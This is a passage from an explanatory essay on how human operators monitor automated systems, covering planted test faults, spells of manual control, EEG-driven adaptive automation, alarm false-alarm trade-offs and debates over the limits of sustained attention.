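Together, the experiments suggest that people learn to distrust only the particular function they have seen fail. If so, instructors would have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately, and they can't demonstrate failures nobody has thought of. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes more broadly that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is too pessimistic about omission errors, which training did reduce, but it is harder to dismiss for commission errors.

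Neither experiment followed people through months of uneventful work. Planted faults are meant to keep reminding people of the lesson. In airport baggage screening, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was a test. If rarity makes people search hastily and hesitate to report what they see, showing them weapons more often should help.

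The experiment with the ten-second key gives some indirect support for this. The students caught 90.9 percent of the automation's failures when it missed 35 percent of faults, but only 79.6 percent when it missed 10 percent. However, Bailey and colleagues got this gain of 11 percentage points by making the automation worse, and even their better automation failed far more often than any real control system. An operator who knows that a fault is a test might also respond differently from one who believes that the automation is unreliable.

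Planted faults can also be used to measure how well people are watching. Two real faults a year are too few to judge an operator by. If the operator catches 80 of 100 planted faults, their true detection rate is probably within about eight percentage points of 80 percent.

The drawbacks of planting test faults depend on the job. Each test takes a baggage screener a few seconds, but a reactor operator might respond to one by shutting down the plant. The software would have to cancel the test before anyone acted on it, and operators might learn to wait for the cancellation. If nearly every weapon a screener sees is a test, the screener has good reason to guess that a real one is a test too. The planted faults also have to vary, since people looking for one kind of object can miss another in plain view.

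### Handing control back for a while

Automation can also return a task to the operator when nothing has failed. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while they did tracking and fuel tasks over three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The control groups left it automated throughout.

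All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for a while detected significantly more failures afterwards. Returning the task only to people who monitor poorly therefore seems to work as well as returning it to everyone, and it spares those who don't need the manual work.

The experiment doesn't show why the manual period helped. Ten minutes of finding every fault by hand may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or made them trust the automation less. The change in routine may also have helped by itself, since Mackworth found that a telephone call alone could raise detection. A comparison group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated activity would have helped separate these explanations.

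The benefit of a spell of manual control lasted for the rest of the experiment, about 40 minutes. The experiment does not show how often an operator would need one over a working year. Manual spells may be acceptable where manual control is safe and only less efficient, but they are a bad idea where the automation is much safer than the person. They would also slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

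### Automation that responds to the operator's brain

A fixed schedule will sometimes give work to an operator who is already alert or busy. Adaptive automation instead changes how much the machine does according to events or the operator's performance or physical state. Some versions use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) developed an engagement index for this purpose. The recording contains rhythms of different speeds, and the index compares the strength, or power, of three of them. Beta waves (13 to 22 cycles per second) tend to be stronger when people are alert. Alpha waves (8 to 13) and theta waves (4 to 8) tend to be stronger when they are relaxed or drowsy. Bailey and colleagues scaled the index like this:

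Engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The table gives invented figures for one person, with each rhythm as a share of the total power.

| | Theta | Alpha | Beta | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10 |
| Drowsy | 35% | 35% | 14% | 4 |

The system first averages the person's engagement over a practice session to get a baseline. It then recalculates the engagement index every two seconds, using the last 20 seconds of the recording. When engagement falls below the baseline, the system gives the person a task to do by hand, which should raise engagement again. When engagement rises above the baseline, the system automates the task again. Engineers call this negative feedback, and a thermostat works the same way.

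Pope and colleagues chose the formula by comparing several candidates in such a loop. They expected a good index to stay stable under negative feedback and become unstable when they reversed the rule. This tests whether an index can control a task, but it doesn't show that someone with a high score would notice a fault.

The loop is also slow. If the person in the table had a baseline of 7 and went suddenly from alert to drowsy, the 20-second window would take roughly eight to ten seconds to show a fall below that baseline. A lapse of a second or two would hardly register.

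Bailey and colleagues tried the loop on another 36 students, switching the tracking task between manual and automatic. For half of the students, their own brain activity controlled the switching. Each student in the control group received the schedule of a student in the first group, so both groups did similar amounts of tracking by hand. The first group detected 86.6 percent of gauge failures, compared with 77.1 percent for the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with 18 students per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

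Students who had scored high on a complacency questionnaire did seem to benefit in one way. They recalled what the surrounding displays had shown about as well as less complacent students when the timing came from their own brains, and less well when it came from someone else's. This is promising, but it is one significant result among many comparisons.

Earlier studies had been more encouraging. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested 36 people and found smaller tracking errors and lower workload when their own brain activity controlled the task. But people who track a target better don't necessarily monitor gauges better, which is closer to an operator's job.

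The students who could switch the automation themselves detected failures about as well as those whose brain activity controlled the switching. The only significant difference Bailey and colleagues found was that the first group had a higher workload. In the brain-controlled system, each spell of automatic tracking lasted only ten seconds on average. Switching control several times a minute is tolerable with a joystick, but it would be unworkable in a chemical plant.

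Automation can also step in when people perform poorly, a trigger that needs no electrodes. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman describes an experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles in which this approach helped people notice changes and lowered their workload more than fixed automation did. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, cites work by Sauer and colleagues in which performance-based triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with letting people choose or responding to events. Both findings may be right, since the studies used different comparisons, and it must be unpleasant to have a machine take over because you are doing badly.

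Johnson combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found a benefit of about 0.30 standard deviations on safety-related measures, such as responding to failures. The plausible range was 0.05 to 0.55. At 0.30, a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would do better than a randomly chosen person without it about 58 percent of the time. Workload improved by about 0.50 standard deviations. The comparison groups included people with no automation as well as people with fixed automation, so these figures don't isolate what adaptation adds. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

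Eye-tracking cameras are less of a nuisance than electrodes. They can detect that an operator has stopped scanning the displays, but not that the operator is looking at a fault without noticing it. Sharpe and colleagues know of no safety-critical industry with validated standards for what a system that monitors the operator's state must be able to do.

### Alarms and how people respond to them

An alarm doesn't require the operator to be looking in the right place. Its weakness comes from the rarity of faults. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that an alarm detects 99 percent of faults and sounds falsely on 1 percent of the checks without one. With p for the proportion of checks with a fault, and H and F for the alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

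pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the operator spends more than 90 hours to find 99 faults.

The designer can make the alarm stricter, but it will then miss more faults. The first row of the table shows the alarm just described, and the other rows show the same detector at stricter settings, with its sensitivity (d') unchanged.

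| False-alarm rate | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% |

False alarms weaken what researchers call compliance, operators' tendency to act when an alarm sounds, while misses weaken reliance, their tendency to carry on with other work because the alarm is silent. Designers usually choose a sensitive setting because missing a hazard is so serious, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the result as high reliance and low compliance. It adds that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the warnings that two aircraft are on conflicting courses may be false.

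Both responses can be reasonable. With the most sensitive setting in the table, an operator who checked the gauges whenever the alarm was silent would find a missed fault about once in 99,000 checks, so there is little point in looking. With the strictest setting, the operator would find one about once in 5,700 checks. But an operator who has learned that ten in 11 alarms are false may be slow to respond to the real one, much as the Miami controller was slow to believe Flight 401's altitude reading.

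A second detector can help a great deal. If the alarm sounded only when two independent detectors both detected a fault, each with a 99 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would catch 98 of the 100 faults and raise only about ten false alarms, so 91 percent of alarms would be real. The detectors have to be independent, which the two matching position estimates on the *Royal Majesty* were not.

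### Whether anyone should have to keep watch

Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that perfect vigilance is theoretically impossible. Attention rises and falls several times a second with the brain's rhythms, and the brain systems that support intense focus cannot sustain it indefinitely. Elite soldiers and experienced meditators last longer than most people but still lapse. In their view, training and stimulants help people manage this limit but don't change it. They therefore recommend that machines do the continuous watching and people make the judgments. For instance, a detector could watch a swimming pool while the lifeguard decides whether a motionless swimmer is drowning or holding their breath.

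The word "perfect" makes the argument easier to defend but less useful, because no detector is perfect either, and an employer needs to know which arrangement misses fewer faults at a tolerable cost. A dip in attention that lasts a fraction of a second can't explain why someone misses a lasting fault. Sharpe and Tyndall also cite an experiment in which people recovered their accuracy as soon as being accurate could let them leave early, which suggests that those people had not yet reached a biological limit.

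Sharpe and colleagues make a more careful case. They concede that nobody has proved a hard limit exists and that motivation has some effect. Their evidence is that performance falls within 5 to 15 minutes in several occupations, including lifeguarding, where experience lessens the decline but doesn't prevent it. They overstate the result when they say that time on watch accounts for most of the variation in performance. Their statistic, partial eta squared, normally leaves out stable differences between people when researchers test the same people repeatedly, and those differences can be large.

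They also do not want to remove operators altogether. Sharpe and Tyndall likewise warn that a system with nobody monitoring it would be vulnerable when the automation failed. That leaves a person who no longer watches but must respond when the detector raises an alarm, and who may know even less about the process than a bored operator would. Sharpe and colleagues suggest handing over control in stages, with a summary of the situation prepared by an AI system, but they know of no such procedure validated for operational use.

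Fairly small changes in training and design have helped people monitor automation. Ten minutes of manual control improved detection, and seeing an aid miss faults reduced omission errors. Sharpe and colleagues also acknowledge research suggesting that experienced operators can partly compensate for the decline by using their knowledge of the situation and the procedures. But none of this shows that people can watch a nearly faultless system well for years, and the successful experiments used automation that failed often.

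Sharpe and colleagues call for trials in realistic simulators that compare rotation, adaptive automation and monitoring of the operator's state with attempts to improve the operator. A fair trial would count false alarms and bungled takeovers as well as detections, since a remedy can raise detection by making people jumpy.

Such a study would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of telling an 80 percent detection rate from a 90 percent one, if each person met only one failure, as on a realistic watch. The experiments on reminders, failure training and brain-controlled automation used between 9 and 40 people each. Airlines and nuclear plants already send their crews to simulators regularly, so they could test that many people over a few years by adding one unannounced failure to a long, dull session.
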